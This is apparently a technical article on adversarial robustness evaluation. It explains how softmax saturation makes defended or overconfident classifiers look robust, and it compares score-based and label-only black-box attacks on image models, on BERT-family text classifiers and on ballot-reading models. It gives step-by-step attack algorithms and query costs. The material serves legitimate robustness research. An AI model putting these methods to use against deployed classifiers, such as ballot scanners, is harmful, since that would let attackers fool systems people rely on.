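Chen and colleagues had met this problem in ordinary networks when they designed ZOO. They write that "the log operator is essential to our black-box attack", because a well-trained network very often gives a distribution in which one class dominates. The logarithm reduces that dominance while preserving the order of the scores. Their objective for causing any error is the log-probability difference from the table, with a floor so that further progress eventually stops lowering it.

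The logarithm undoes the softmax, since the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this to turn a strong white-box attack into one that needs only the output probabilities. The attack fails when the smaller probabilities become zero, which happened in most cases on the network distilled at a temperature of 100.

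The attacker has to use the difference between two log-probabilities. A single log-probability differs from its logit by an amount that is the same for every class but, as *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) points out, changes from one image to the next. The log of the top probability alone therefore can't replace a logit, and on a saturated output it is log 1 = 0.

When the smaller probability is returned as zero, ZOO's loss is infinite, since Chen and colleagues define log 0 as minus infinity. The estimator then subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives "not a number". Adding a tiny constant inside the logarithm prevents this, but all the probes then have the same finite loss, so the estimated gradient is zero again.

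Following only the wrong class's probability is less fragile than following the difference between the two classes' probabilities. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) attacks detectors that classify video frames as real or fake. It has no access to the logits, so it uses NES to estimate the gradient of the target class's probability. At a margin of 40 that gradient is tiny, but floating-point numbers near zero keep their relative precision. Since the attack uses only the sign of each component, at full precision it should still find the right direction. If it used the probability difference instead, the tiny changes would be lost to rounding when subtracted from 1.

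Descriptions of these attacks often overlook the distinction between probabilities and their logarithms. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference between the two largest probabilities as the widely used objective and cites ZOO among its examples, although ZOO uses logarithms. This hardly matters for an unsaturated model, but at a margin of 40 and full precision, ZOO's published objective would register the drop of 0.5, while the objective described in the paper would produce a tie.

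### What Square Attack's code reads

In the Square Attack paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe an attacker who can query the predicted probability distribution. The implementation in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, uses the logits instead, and its default loss is the logit margin. Torchattacks' version of SPSA also uses a logit margin as its loss. Softmax saturation doesn't affect either implementation as long as the user passes in a model that outputs logits.

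If the model already ends in a softmax, the code treats the probabilities as logits, so Square Attack optimizes the difference between probabilities. Two evaluators can therefore run the same attack on the same network and get very different robust accuracies, depending on whether they include the softmax in the model. Testing with logits also gives the attack more information than customers would have if the service returned only rounded probabilities. Success in such a test shows that adversarial examples exist, but not that a customer could find them with this attack.

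Ties can also end a run too early. The code treats a margin of exactly zero as a success and stops working on that image. Suppose a model outputs a separate sigmoid for each class, and the outputs for the correct class and one other have both rounded to 1. The margin is then zero after the first query, so the search stops. A final check of the predicted label then counts the image as robust if the tie resolves in favour of the correct class.

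### When scores add nothing to labels

In the extreme case, the reported scores depend only on the label. The classifier returns one fixed vector, for instance (1.0000, 0.0000), whenever it predicts "cat", and another whenever it predicts "dog". A label-only attacker can then simulate any score-based attack with the same number of queries and the same result.

In the proof, a label-only attacker simulates a score-based attack A by running it on their own computer. Each time A requests the scores of an image, the attacker submits that image to the classifier, reads the label and gives A the fixed vector for that label, which is the vector the classifier would have reported. A's first query depends only on the starting image, its correct label and A's random draws, so it is the same query that A would make with real scores. If the first t replies match the real ones, query t + 1 is also the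 same, and so is its reply. By induction the whole run is identical, including the final image, so the label-only attacker succeeds exactly as often as A at every query budget.

The simulation requires knowing the fixed output vector for each class. When outputs round to zeros and a one, anyone can write these vectors down without querying the model. If a service instead reported 0.97 for every picture it labelled "cat", an attacker would need one scored reply per class to learn the vectors. After that, the scores would give the attacker no information beyond the labels.

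Conversely, anyone who receives the scores can find the label by taking the largest score. The best possible score-based and label-only attacks are therefore equally strong against a fully saturated classifier. Particular attacks can still differ in strength. Square Attack is designed to follow changes in the loss, and without them it makes poor use of the labels it still receives. Its failure on fully saturated outputs is therefore weak evidence that a purpose-built label-only attack would fail.

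### Where the equivalence breaks down

The proof assumes that every reply in the run is the standard vector for its label. The real attack and its simulation stay identical until a query returns something else, and from then on the scores may help the attack. Few classifiers meet this assumption for every image. A cat picture with a margin of 5 prints as 0.9933, and Square Attack can use that score from the start, even if most pictures in the same test set print as 1.0000. Robust accuracy under a score-based attack then averages over images on which the attack works normally and images on which the scores give it almost no information.

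An attacker can also learn about the margin from the scores of other classes. With separate sigmoids, "cat" can print as 1.0000 while "dog" prints as 0.0312 and rises as the attack makes progress, so the difference between the two probabilities is still useful even though the top score never changes. This is impossible with a softmax rounded to four decimals, because when the top score prints as 1.0000, every other class prints as 0.0000. If a softmax service prints significant digits instead of a fixed number of decimals, the attacker can still use the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities.

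Attackers can also leave the plateau by starting from a blend of two pictures near the decision boundary. Given a cat picture with a margin of 400 and a dog picture with a margin of −400, they can blend the two and repeatedly halve the interval in which the label changes. If the margin falls steadily along the line between the pictures, they need at most seven queries to reach a blend whose margin is within 9.9 of zero, where four-decimal scores vary again. There, a score-based attacker learns more from each nearby probe than a label-only attacker does, however saturated the original picture's scores were.

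Larger logits make this readable zone thinner. With the cat-and-dog classifier's logits multiplied by 1,000, changing the first pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the margin by 78. The readable zone covers a margin range of only about 20, so the attacker can easily step over it. Even a blend that lands inside the zone usually differs from the cat picture by far more than the perturbation budget. The attacker still has to work back along the boundary towards the original, and can use only the labels wherever the scores saturate on the way.

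## How hard is the attack when only the label is informative?

Multiplying the cat-and-dog classifier's logits by 1,000 changes none of its labels, so a label-only attack with the same random draws sends the same queries and ends at the same image. The same is true of any strictly increasing function applied to all the logits, because the largest logit stays the largest. Brendel and colleagues tried a label-only attack on distilled networks and describe such attacks as immune to defences of this kind.

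This assumes that the service compares logits to pick the label. If it compares rounded probabilities, saturation can produce ties, which software usually breaks by choosing the class listed first. This hardly matters with a two-class softmax, because both probabilities round to 0.5000 only when the margin is within 0.0002 of zero. Separate sigmoids can tie over a much larger region, as the earlier logits of 18 and 25 do in 32-bit arithmetic. If 18 is the logit for "cat", 25 is the logit for "dog", and "cat" is listed first, the service returns "cat". To change the label to "dog", an attacker must push the "cat" logit below about 16.6, even though it is already below the "dog" logit. A label-only attack still applies, but an evaluator who takes labels from the logits would be testing a different classifier from the deployed one.

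### Labels change only at the boundary

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, point out that an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change helped unless the label flips. Useful queries therefore lie close to the decision boundary, and very close in high dimensions. Random changes to 3,072 pixel values mostly cancel, so a random probe of length r typically moves only about r/55 towards the boundary. The bound in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) puts the chance of crossing a flat boundary below one in ten million, even for a probe ten times as long as the distance to it.

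Most label-only attacks start with an image that the classifier already labels wrongly, even if it barely resembles the original. Random pixel noise usually works. A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, can start with a real picture of that class. The attacker then moves the image closer to the original while keeping its label wrong, and succeeds once the image is within the perturbation budget of the original.

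Brendel and colleagues published the first such attack to work on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack:

1. Start from an image of random pixels that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Draw a random change, scale it to a fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjust it so that this distance stays the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
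4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong, otherwise go back to the previous one, and repeat from step 2.

The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward steps as it runs. If the sideways step is short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the step. It has converged when the inward step shrinks to zero.

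On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack found changes as small as those of good white-box attacks, but it averaged 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. Many of the Boundary Attack's queries go into the last refinements, long after the changes have become nearly invisible. The attack also wastes queries because a rejected step provides no information except that this step should not be taken.

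### Rebuilding a score from labels

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* replaces the missing score with a value computed from labels. The attacker adds slight random noise to each of 50 copies of the current image and records the fraction that get the target label. Near the boundary, this fraction varies smoothly between zero and one, so the attacker can use it as a probability and estimate its gradient with NES. The attack starts from a picture of the target class and alternates between raising the fraction and blending in more of the original image.

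The rebuilt score can't saturate the way a softmax does, because its steepness depends on the amount of noise and not on the scale of the logits. But it is still flat wherever the input is too far from the boundary for the noise to reach it. All 50 copies then get the same label, so the share gives the attacker no more information than a single label would. The method also takes many queries. With the published settings, one gradient estimate uses 50 rebuilt scores of 50 queries each, or 2,500 queries.

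### Searching for the nearest boundary

Another approach is to search for the direction θ along which the decision boundary is closest to the original image. The attacker can measure the distance to the boundary along θ, written g(θ), exactly from labels alone. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) introduced this formulation, known as OPT. It measures g by binary search, which takes tens of queries each time, and estimates the gradient of g from small changes in direction.

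*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a single query to test whether a new direction is better. The attacker moves the old distance g(θ) along the new direction and reads the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer in that direction. Sign-OPT averages 200 of these results to find a direction of improvement. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 4,000 queries each, it found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for 73% of images, compared with 37% for OPT and 2.3% for the Boundary Attack.

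RayS works without gradient estimates. For the ℓ∞ norm, the strongest attacks usually change every pixel by the full amount, so Chen and Gu consider only directions made of +1s and −1s. The search starts with +1 everywhere, flips the sign of a block of pixels, and makes the same one-query check at the current best distance. If the check fails, RayS drops the flip; otherwise, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance. The blocks get smaller as the search continues, and there are no step sizes to tune.

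*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) also avoids most of the binary search. It tries two flips at the same distance and adjusts that distance until one gives a wrong label and the other doesn't, without measuring either boundary precisely. If the test distance is the median of the likely boundary distances, each round separates the two directions about half the time. The comparison therefore takes two rounds of two queries on average, while the binary search in RayS takes about ten queries for one direction.

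### HopSkipJump, with an example

HopSkipJump follows the boundary like the Boundary Attack, but uses the label of every probe, including those that fail. Iteration t has three parts:

1. **Binary search.** Halve the interval between the misclassified image and the original x* until it is very short, and keep the misclassified end, x_t.
2. **Direction estimate.** Send B = 100√t random probes x_t + δu_b, where each u_b has length one. Record φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and compute

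   v = [1/(B − 1)] Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

   where φ̄ is the average of the φ_b.
3. **Step.** Move from x_t along v by ‖x_t − x*‖/√t, and halve that length until the label is wrong.

Because x_t lies slightly beyond the boundary, more probes land on one side than on the other, and subtracting φ̄ reduces the random error in this case. The ℓ∞ version steps along the sign of each component of v.

Suppose a cat picture has only two adjustable pixels, and a and b are the changes to them in hundredths of the pixel range. The classifier labels the picture "dog" when 0.6a + 0.8b exceeds 1. The boundary point nearest the original picture is (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1, but the attacker knows only that (4, 0) is labeled "dog". For simplicity, the four probes point along the axes and have length 0.1.

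| Query | Change (a, b) | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | dog | binary search |
| 2 | (1, 0) | cat | binary search |
| 3 | (1.5, 0) | cat | binary search |
| 4 | (1.75, 0) | dog | binary search |
| 5 | (1.625, 0) | cat | binary search |
| 6 | (1.6875, 0) | dog | binary search |
| 7 | (1.7875, 0) | dog | probe |
| 8 | (1.5875, 0) | cat | probe |
| 9 | (1.6875, 0.1) | dog | probe |
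| 10 | (1.6875, −0.1) | cat | probe |

Adding the "dog" probes and subtracting the "cat" probes gives a direction of (0.71, 0.71), which is 8 degrees off the true perpendicular, (0.6, 0.8). The first step has length 1.69 and leads to (2.88, 1.19), which is still labelled "dog". That point is further from the original, but the line from it back to the original crosses the boundary at (1.07, 0.44), which is 1.16 from the original. One more round with the same four probe directions reduces the distance to 1.07. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 would not change any entry in the table.

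Real images have far more dimensions, and the direction estimate suffers. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive a formula for the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true perpendicular. For n probes in d dimensions around a point on a sharp boundary, it becomes

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (π/2)(d − 1)/n)

With 100 probes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. To keep the cosine constant, the number of probes must grow in proportion to the input dimension d. The number of binary search queries grows much more slowly, from about 18 on CIFAR-10 to 26 on ImageNet at the published precision.

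### What losing the scores costs

If an attacker averages random probes in the same way but weights them by exact score changes, the factor π/2 in the formula becomes 1, provided the score is locally linear. A label-only attacker at the boundary therefore needs only about 57% more probes to find an equally good direction. The larger handicap is probably that a label-only attack usually starts far outside the budget and has to work its way in, while a score-based attack starts at the original picture.

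Published measurements show much larger gaps, although few of them compare attacks under the same conditions. The table lists results on Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports the targeted results, Chen and Gu report the results for HopSkipJump and RayS, and Wang and colleagues report the result for the median version of ADBA.

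| Attack | What it reads | Goal | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | all probabilities | chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES with blending | top label and its probability | chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Noisy copies | label | chosen label | 90% | 2,700,000 |
| HopSkipJump | label | any error | 23.7% | 362 |
| RayS | label | any error | 98.9% | 370 |
| ADBA | label | any error | 99.8% | 148 |

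For targeted attacks, losing all the scores multiplied the median number of queries by about 230. The comparison is rough, since the label-only attack ran on 100 images instead of 1,000 and the attacks had no common query limit. Most of the increase comes from the attack's method of rebuilding scores, which takes 50 queries per score. Removing just the last remaining score multiplied the number of queries by 54. Attacks that don't rebuild scores don't need these extra queries.

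The untargeted attacks in the table all had a limit of 10,000 queries, and none used scores. At the same perturbation budget, Wang and colleagues report a median of 115 queries for ADBA on VGG-19, while Square Attack needed only one on the related VGG-16-BN. We can infer little about the value of scores from that gap, because a label-only attacker could also submit the stripes that Square Attack starts with.

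Chen and Gu gave score-based and label-only attacks the same limit of 40,000 queries, but tested them on CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. On one adversarially trained model, the score-based Square Attack left a robust accuracy of 52.7% and the label-only RayS left 54.0%, so with enough queries, losing the scores hardly mattered. The choice of label-only attack mattered far more, since HopSkipJump left 76.8%. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021), in *SurFree*, put the historical gap on ImageNet at "a factor of ten", based on their reading of the literature, in which score-based attacks had come down to under a thousand queries and label-only attacks to some thousands. RayS and ADBA now need a few hundred queries for a typical untargeted ℓ∞ attack, so a fixed ratio would be misleading.

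The choice of norm accounts for part of the difference. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture change, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 19.4. Tests in the ℓ2 norm often allow a distance of only 3 or 5, so they take more queries even when the attack is equally good. Some attacks also suit one norm better, though the evidence on HopSkipJump conflicts. Chen and Gu report that it succeeded on only 19.9% of images on ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries, and Wang and colleagues report 12.7%. In the HopSkipJump paper, however, the median ℓ∞ distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the images were well within 0.05. The networks' weights and the test images differed, but a gap this large suggests a difference in settings or implementation, so it would be unwise to rank HopSkipJump on the low figures alone.

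Targeting a chosen label increases the required perturbation slightly on small images and greatly on large ones. After 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured median ℓ2 distances of 0.13 for HopSkipJump without a target and 0.21 with one. On ImageNet, the distances were 0.84 and 10.95. ImageNet has more classes as well as more pixels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of image size from that of the number of classes.

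### When label-only attacks fail

With a small query budget, the attack may run out of queries while its image is still far from the original. On an ImageNet classifier, Maho and colleagues found that HopSkipJump came within an ℓ2 distance of 5 on only 7% of images after 500 queries and 13% after 2,000. The distance doesn't shrink while the attack estimates a direction, and these estimates use up most of a small budget. Operators who limit or monitor queries exploit the attack's need for many of them.

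SurFree uses no queries to estimate directions. It picks a random plane through the original and the current boundary point, and searches along the circle whose diameter joins them. If the boundary is a straight line in that plane, its nearest point to the original lies on this circle. In the two-pixel example, the circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (1.67, 0) passes through the nearest boundary point, (0.6, 0.8). SurFree did much better than HopSkipJump, but still reached the ℓ2 distance of 5 on only 23% of images after 500 queries and 50% after 2,000.

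A poor starting point can lead the attack to a part of the boundary that is never close to the original image. On one photograph of a chickadee, QEBA, which also estimates gradients at the boundary, was still at a distance of 20.8 after 1,000 queries. Its image had been labeled "stingray" since early in the run. SurFree had reached 0.9 with a different wrong label. Chen and colleagues suspect the same problem in targeted HopSkipJump, which starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class. An attacker can restart, or do as Sign-OPT does and try 100 random directions, then begin with the best. But the starting point doesn't always matter. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended at two different solutions, about equally far from the original.

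Randomised models hinder the attack more, because binary search can't recover from a wrong answer. If query 2 in the example had returned "dog" by mistake, the search would have continued between 0 and 1, where every picture is a "cat", and the probes around its endpoint would have given no information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by replacing a share of the labels at random. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance to the boundary in the direction each attack found, divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

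| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer helps, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still performed worse at 10% noise. PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of the correct label follows a sigmoid along the line between the two images. It estimates the curve's centre, steepness and noise level together, and sends each query where the answer should be most informative. It then calculates how many probes it needs to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a noiseless model. If each yes-or-no answer flips with probability ν, the number of probes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ν)², which is only 1.23 at 5% and 1.56 at 10%. Noise therefore does little harm to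 the averaging over many probes, and mainly disrupts the binary search.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used PopSkipJump to attack models that randomly switch off parts of the network, add noise to the image, or crop and resize it. The randomness increased the number of queries needed, which could reach a million at high noise levels, but it did not remove the adversarial examples. PopSkipJump found changes about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the randomness.

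Saturation can even help a label-only attacker if the service draws its answer at random according to the softmax probabilities. Without saturation, a picture whose top class has a probability of 0.71 gets a different label 29% of the time. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes almost every draw return the top class, which removes the noise that would have misled HopSkipJump's binary search, except very close to the boundary.

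## Which defences and models have looked robust for this reason?

Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that looked robust largely because its outputs were saturated. Its designers trained a network at a high temperature T, then used its probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same architecture, also at temperature T. They hoped the softer labels would keep the second network from overfitting. After training, the second network ran at temperature 1, which saturated its outputs.

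Distillation looked robust in early results. According to the abstract of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. One of these was a white-box attack that fools a classifier by using gradients to choose a few pixels to change.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt defensive distillation for handwritten digits. They chose T = 100, the hardest of the proposed settings to attack, at which the unmodified few-pixel attack succeeded 0.45% of the time. To restore the gradient, they divided the logits by T before the softmax. They also made two smaller changes, picking pixels one at a time instead of in pairs and combining two gradient terms by subtraction instead of multiplication. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36 pixels on average.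 On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. These results give no sign that distillation protects a network, though they don't prove that it makes one weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

Saturation may not explain all of the original failure. The few-pixel attack, as first published, uses gradients of the logits, which don't saturate. Its designers told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the softmax outputs when attacking distilled networks, where those outputs' gradients do vanish. Carlini and Wagner add that the logit version could also fail, because it gives every class equal weight. It may reject a useful pixel because that pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class from −40 to −20. They argue that larger logits make this problem worse.

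But scaling the logits can't have that effect on its own. The published attack chooses the pair of pixels with the largest product of two gradient terms. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000, so the attack still chooses the same pair. If the logit version does fail on distilled networks, those networks must differ from ordinary ones in more than the scale of their logits.

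Other attacks leave little doubt that distilled networks still had adversarial examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced three white-box attacks, each using a different measure of the change to an image. All three succeeded on every image, for both distilled and ordinary networks. The paper also showed that adversarial examples found on an ordinary network could fool the distilled one, an attack that saturation can't block.

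Brendel and colleagues ran their label-only Boundary Attack on distilled networks. They measured the squared ℓ2 distance between each image and its adversarial example, divided it by the number of pixel values, and took the median over 1,000 images.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

A simple one-step gradient attack failed completely on both distilled networks. Measured by the square root of the reported squared distance, the Boundary Attack needed changes 8% larger on the distilled network than on the undistilled one for MNIST, and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the CIFAR-10 distances are about 0.13 for the undistilled network and 0.20 for the distilled one, both tiny. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10.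 The comparison uses only one network of each kind per dataset, so the CIFAR-10 difference could reflect a slight real benefit from distillation, chance variation between training runs, or a less thorough search on the distilled network.

### Saturation inside the network

In March 2017, Nayebi and Ganguli proposed a defence that saturates the network's internal units instead of its output, using a training penalty that pushes each sigmoid unit towards 0 or 1. Gradient-based attacks failed against it, and Brendel and Bethge published a reply the following month. Brendel and colleagues later attributed the failures to vanishing gradients. Like distillation, this defence is now mainly of historical interest.

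Reading logits instead of probabilities, the usual remedy for saturated outputs, may not work against this mechanism. A sigmoid unit with output s multiplies the gradient passing through it by s(1 − s), which is almost zero when the unit is saturated. The logits depend on the image only through these units, so an attacker who reads them still gets almost no gradient. A score-based attacker should have the same difficulty if a probe is too small to change any unit's stored output, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, since the published dispute concerned gradients.

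### Two defences with extreme logits

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences and found that the evaluations of two had numerical problems near the output. Neither defence was designed to cause saturation.

One such defence was an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, which Verma and Swami published in 2019. They assigned each class a string of zeros and ones and trained a separate network to predict each bit. The ensemble chooses the class whose string is closest to the predicted bits. An attacker therefore has to fool several networks at once, each trained on a different task.

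Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure is impossible for a real defence, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found a likely cause. The code passed each network's output through a sigmoid, then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. Each of these steps can lose information about a confident prediction.

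Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with a loss computed from the raw outputs, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran the attack five times per class from random starting points, and counted a success if any step fooled the ensemble. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Repairing the arithmetic accounted for at least 37 of the 57 points of the drop. The repairs were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. The rest of the drop came from standard ways of strengthening an attack, so the original evaluation would probably have been somewhat too optimistic even with stable arithmetic.

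The other defence, from Pang and colleagues (2020), replaces the usual training loss. It fixes a target point for each class in advance and trains the network to map every image close to its class's point. The network predicts the class with the nearest point and computes probabilities by applying a softmax to the negative distances, which serve as logits. Pang and colleagues called the method the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, after the way they chose the points.

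For a typical image, the largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. At a margin of 200, a 32-bit softmax returns exactly one for the top class and exactly zero for the others, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is also zero. These logits reminded Tramèr and colleagues of distillation, so they tried the remedy used against distillation and divided the logits by a large constant. This reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%.

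They then stopped using the softmax. For each wrong class, they changed the image to reduce the squared distance between the network's output and that class's target point. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

Dividing the logits thus accounted for about a quarter of the total fall. Saturation weakened the original attack somewhat, but cross-entropy was a poor objective for the attack even with usable gradients. The final attack used both a new loss and a separate attempt for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues don't distinguish their effects. They leave it to the reader to test whether an ordinary margin loss would also have worked. An evaluator who stopped after dividing the logits by a constant would have reported a robust accuracy of 18% for a defence that had almost none.

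### Overconfident text classifiers

All of these evaluations used attacks that compute gradients. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) come much closer to measuring how saturation affects an attack that uses scores. They fine-tuned three standard language models, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, to classify short texts. One task was to classify film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative.

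They attacked these classifiers with four programs that edit the text and check the classifier's output. Textfooler, PWWS and BAE replace words, while DeepWordBug misspells them. Textfooler and PWWS rank the words by how much each affects the reported probability and edit the most influential first. DeepWordBug also uses the model's scores to choose its edits. Raina and colleagues class it as a white-box attack, but the title of the paper that introduced it begins *Black-Box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences*.

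In their central experiment, Raina and colleagues divided the logits of a trained DeBERTa model by a temperature far below 1, whose value they don't state. The average confidence on unaltered reviews rose from 97.1% to 99.98%. Every prediction stayed the same, so exactly the same texts fool both versions, and any difference in the results comes from the attack failing to find those texts. The table gives the percentage of reviews that the model still classified correctly under attack. Without an attack, it classified 89% correctly.

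| Attack | Ordinary model | Overconfident copy | Copy after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31 | 38 | 31 |
| Textfooler | 18 | 54 | 18 |
| PWWS | 20 | 59 | 20 |
| DeepWordBug | 20 | 66 | 22 |

For the last column, they chose a new temperature that matched the model's confidence to its accuracy on a separate set of reviews. They ran the attacks on this recalibrated model and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident copy. Almost all of the apparent robustness disappeared.

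The size of the effect varied with the task and the attack. On AGNews, a collection of news articles in four categories, overconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy under Textfooler from 32% to 85%, close to its 94% on unaltered articles. On tweets sorted by emotion, accuracy under the same attack rose only from 6% to 17%. RoBERTa and BERT showed the same pattern as DeBERTa on film reviews. Overconfidence weakened BAE the least on the reviews, but BAE was also the weakest attack on the ordinary model, so its success rate had less room to fall.

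### Ties in the word ranking

Raina and colleagues say the attacks failed because the model's extreme confidence left them with a very noisy signal. To test this, they compared how each attack ranked the words of a film review on the two versions of the model. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for Textfooler, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The film reviews have only two classes, so in exact arithmetic a change of temperature can't alter the order of the probabilities. If deleting "dreadful" lowers the confidence more than deleting "rather", it does so at every temperature. Textfooler ranks words by these drops, so its order should have been identical on both versions. Rounding probably explains the difference. When the confidence is stored as exactly 1 with or without a word, many words tie, and the program orders them arbitrarily. PWWS ranks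 words by the product of two quantities, so its order could change somewhat even without rounding.

Extreme underconfidence weakens the attacks for a similar reason. Raina and colleagues also used a temperature far above 1, which lowered the average confidence to 50.00007%. In 32-bit arithmetic, only about a dozen numbers lie between 0.5 and that value, so many different margins must round to the same probability. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was then 32% on film reviews instead of 20%, and accuracy under Textfooler was 59% on AGNews instead of 32%. The effect was smaller than with overconfidence, but it shows that outputs can hide the margin without being near zero or one.

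### Overconfidence by accident

Raina and colleagues found that an established training method can produce the same overconfidence as dividing the logits by a small number. The method, Danskin's Descent Direction, is a form of adversarial training developed for images. When they adapted it to text, the model's average confidence was 99.97%. Its accuracy on film reviews under the four attacks was between 39% and 67%, but fell to between 18% and 32% after recalibration, about the same as for the ordinary model.

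They traced the overconfidence to one step in the algorithm, which rescales the training gradient to length one before every update. Without this step, the average confidence was 97.0%. Adding it to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised the confidence from 97.1% to 99.96% and Textfooler's figure from 18% to 47%. A plausible reason is that rescaling gives every batch the same influence. Batches that the model already classifies correctly normally produce small gradients, but after rescaling they increase the margins as strongly as other batches do.

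The illusion of robustness also depended on settings that seem unrelated to confidence. The Danskin method searches for several adversarial examples per text during training. With three examples and three search steps each, accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 67% before recalibration and 23% after. With five examples and seven steps, it was 35% before and 32% after. Results varied a lot between runs, but a developer could evidently create or remove most of the illusion while tuning the method for other reasons.

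Raina and colleagues also tested a method very close to distillation but without the second network. They trained a model at a temperature of 200, with rescaled gradients, and used it at a temperature of 1. Its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 67% before recalibration and 35% after. A comparable model trained at the normal temperature had an accuracy of 21% after recalibration, so the apparent gain of 46 percentage points shrank to 14.

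Raina and colleagues regard this remainder as genuine robustness. That is possible, since training at a high temperature changes the weights as well as the scale of the logits. But the 35% is only an upper bound from score-based attacks, and they didn't run a label-only attack to confirm it. The benefit also isn't universal, since on the full AGNews dataset a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under Textfooler from 29% to 24%.

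### Ballot readers with no defence

*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports saturation in image classifiers that nobody had tried to defend. The classifiers decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot, using a greyscale image of 40 by 50 pixels. The attacker is a dishonest or compromised printer who wants an apparently empty bubble to count as a vote. The researchers trained six kinds of model, from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to image transformers with over 56 million.

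They used two training sets. One contained 42,679 images of clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles. The other added 423,703 "swatches", artificial marks that lie close to the border between filled and empty for an optical scanner. All the attacks started from clear bubbles.

The researchers ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles to look for vanishing gradients. A ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles gave average outputs of [1.0, 0.0] for filled bubbles and [0.0, 1.0] for empty ones. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images, so PGD couldn't move from its starting point, even with full access to the model.

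A smaller convolutional network also output [1.0, 0.0] for filled bubbles, and all 500 gradients were zero. For empty bubbles, the average probability of "filled" was 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ rather than exactly zero, and none of the gradients were zero. The attack can therefore move on empty bubbles, but it may go in the wrong direction because rounding has removed the correct class's term from the gradient.

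The researchers then examined two swatches that look alike and belong to the same class. For swatch A, the ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and the gradient was zero. For swatch B, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of 36.6, and the gradient was nonzero. The smaller probability for B is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which a 32-bit float can easily represent.

The paper says that the smaller probability for A underflows to zero, but its true value is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which the 32-bit format can still represent as a subnormal number. The zero therefore probably came from hardware or software that replaces subnormals with zero. The paper also attributes some zero gradients to a faster, less precise number format that graphics processors use for some steps, but it doesn't measure how many.

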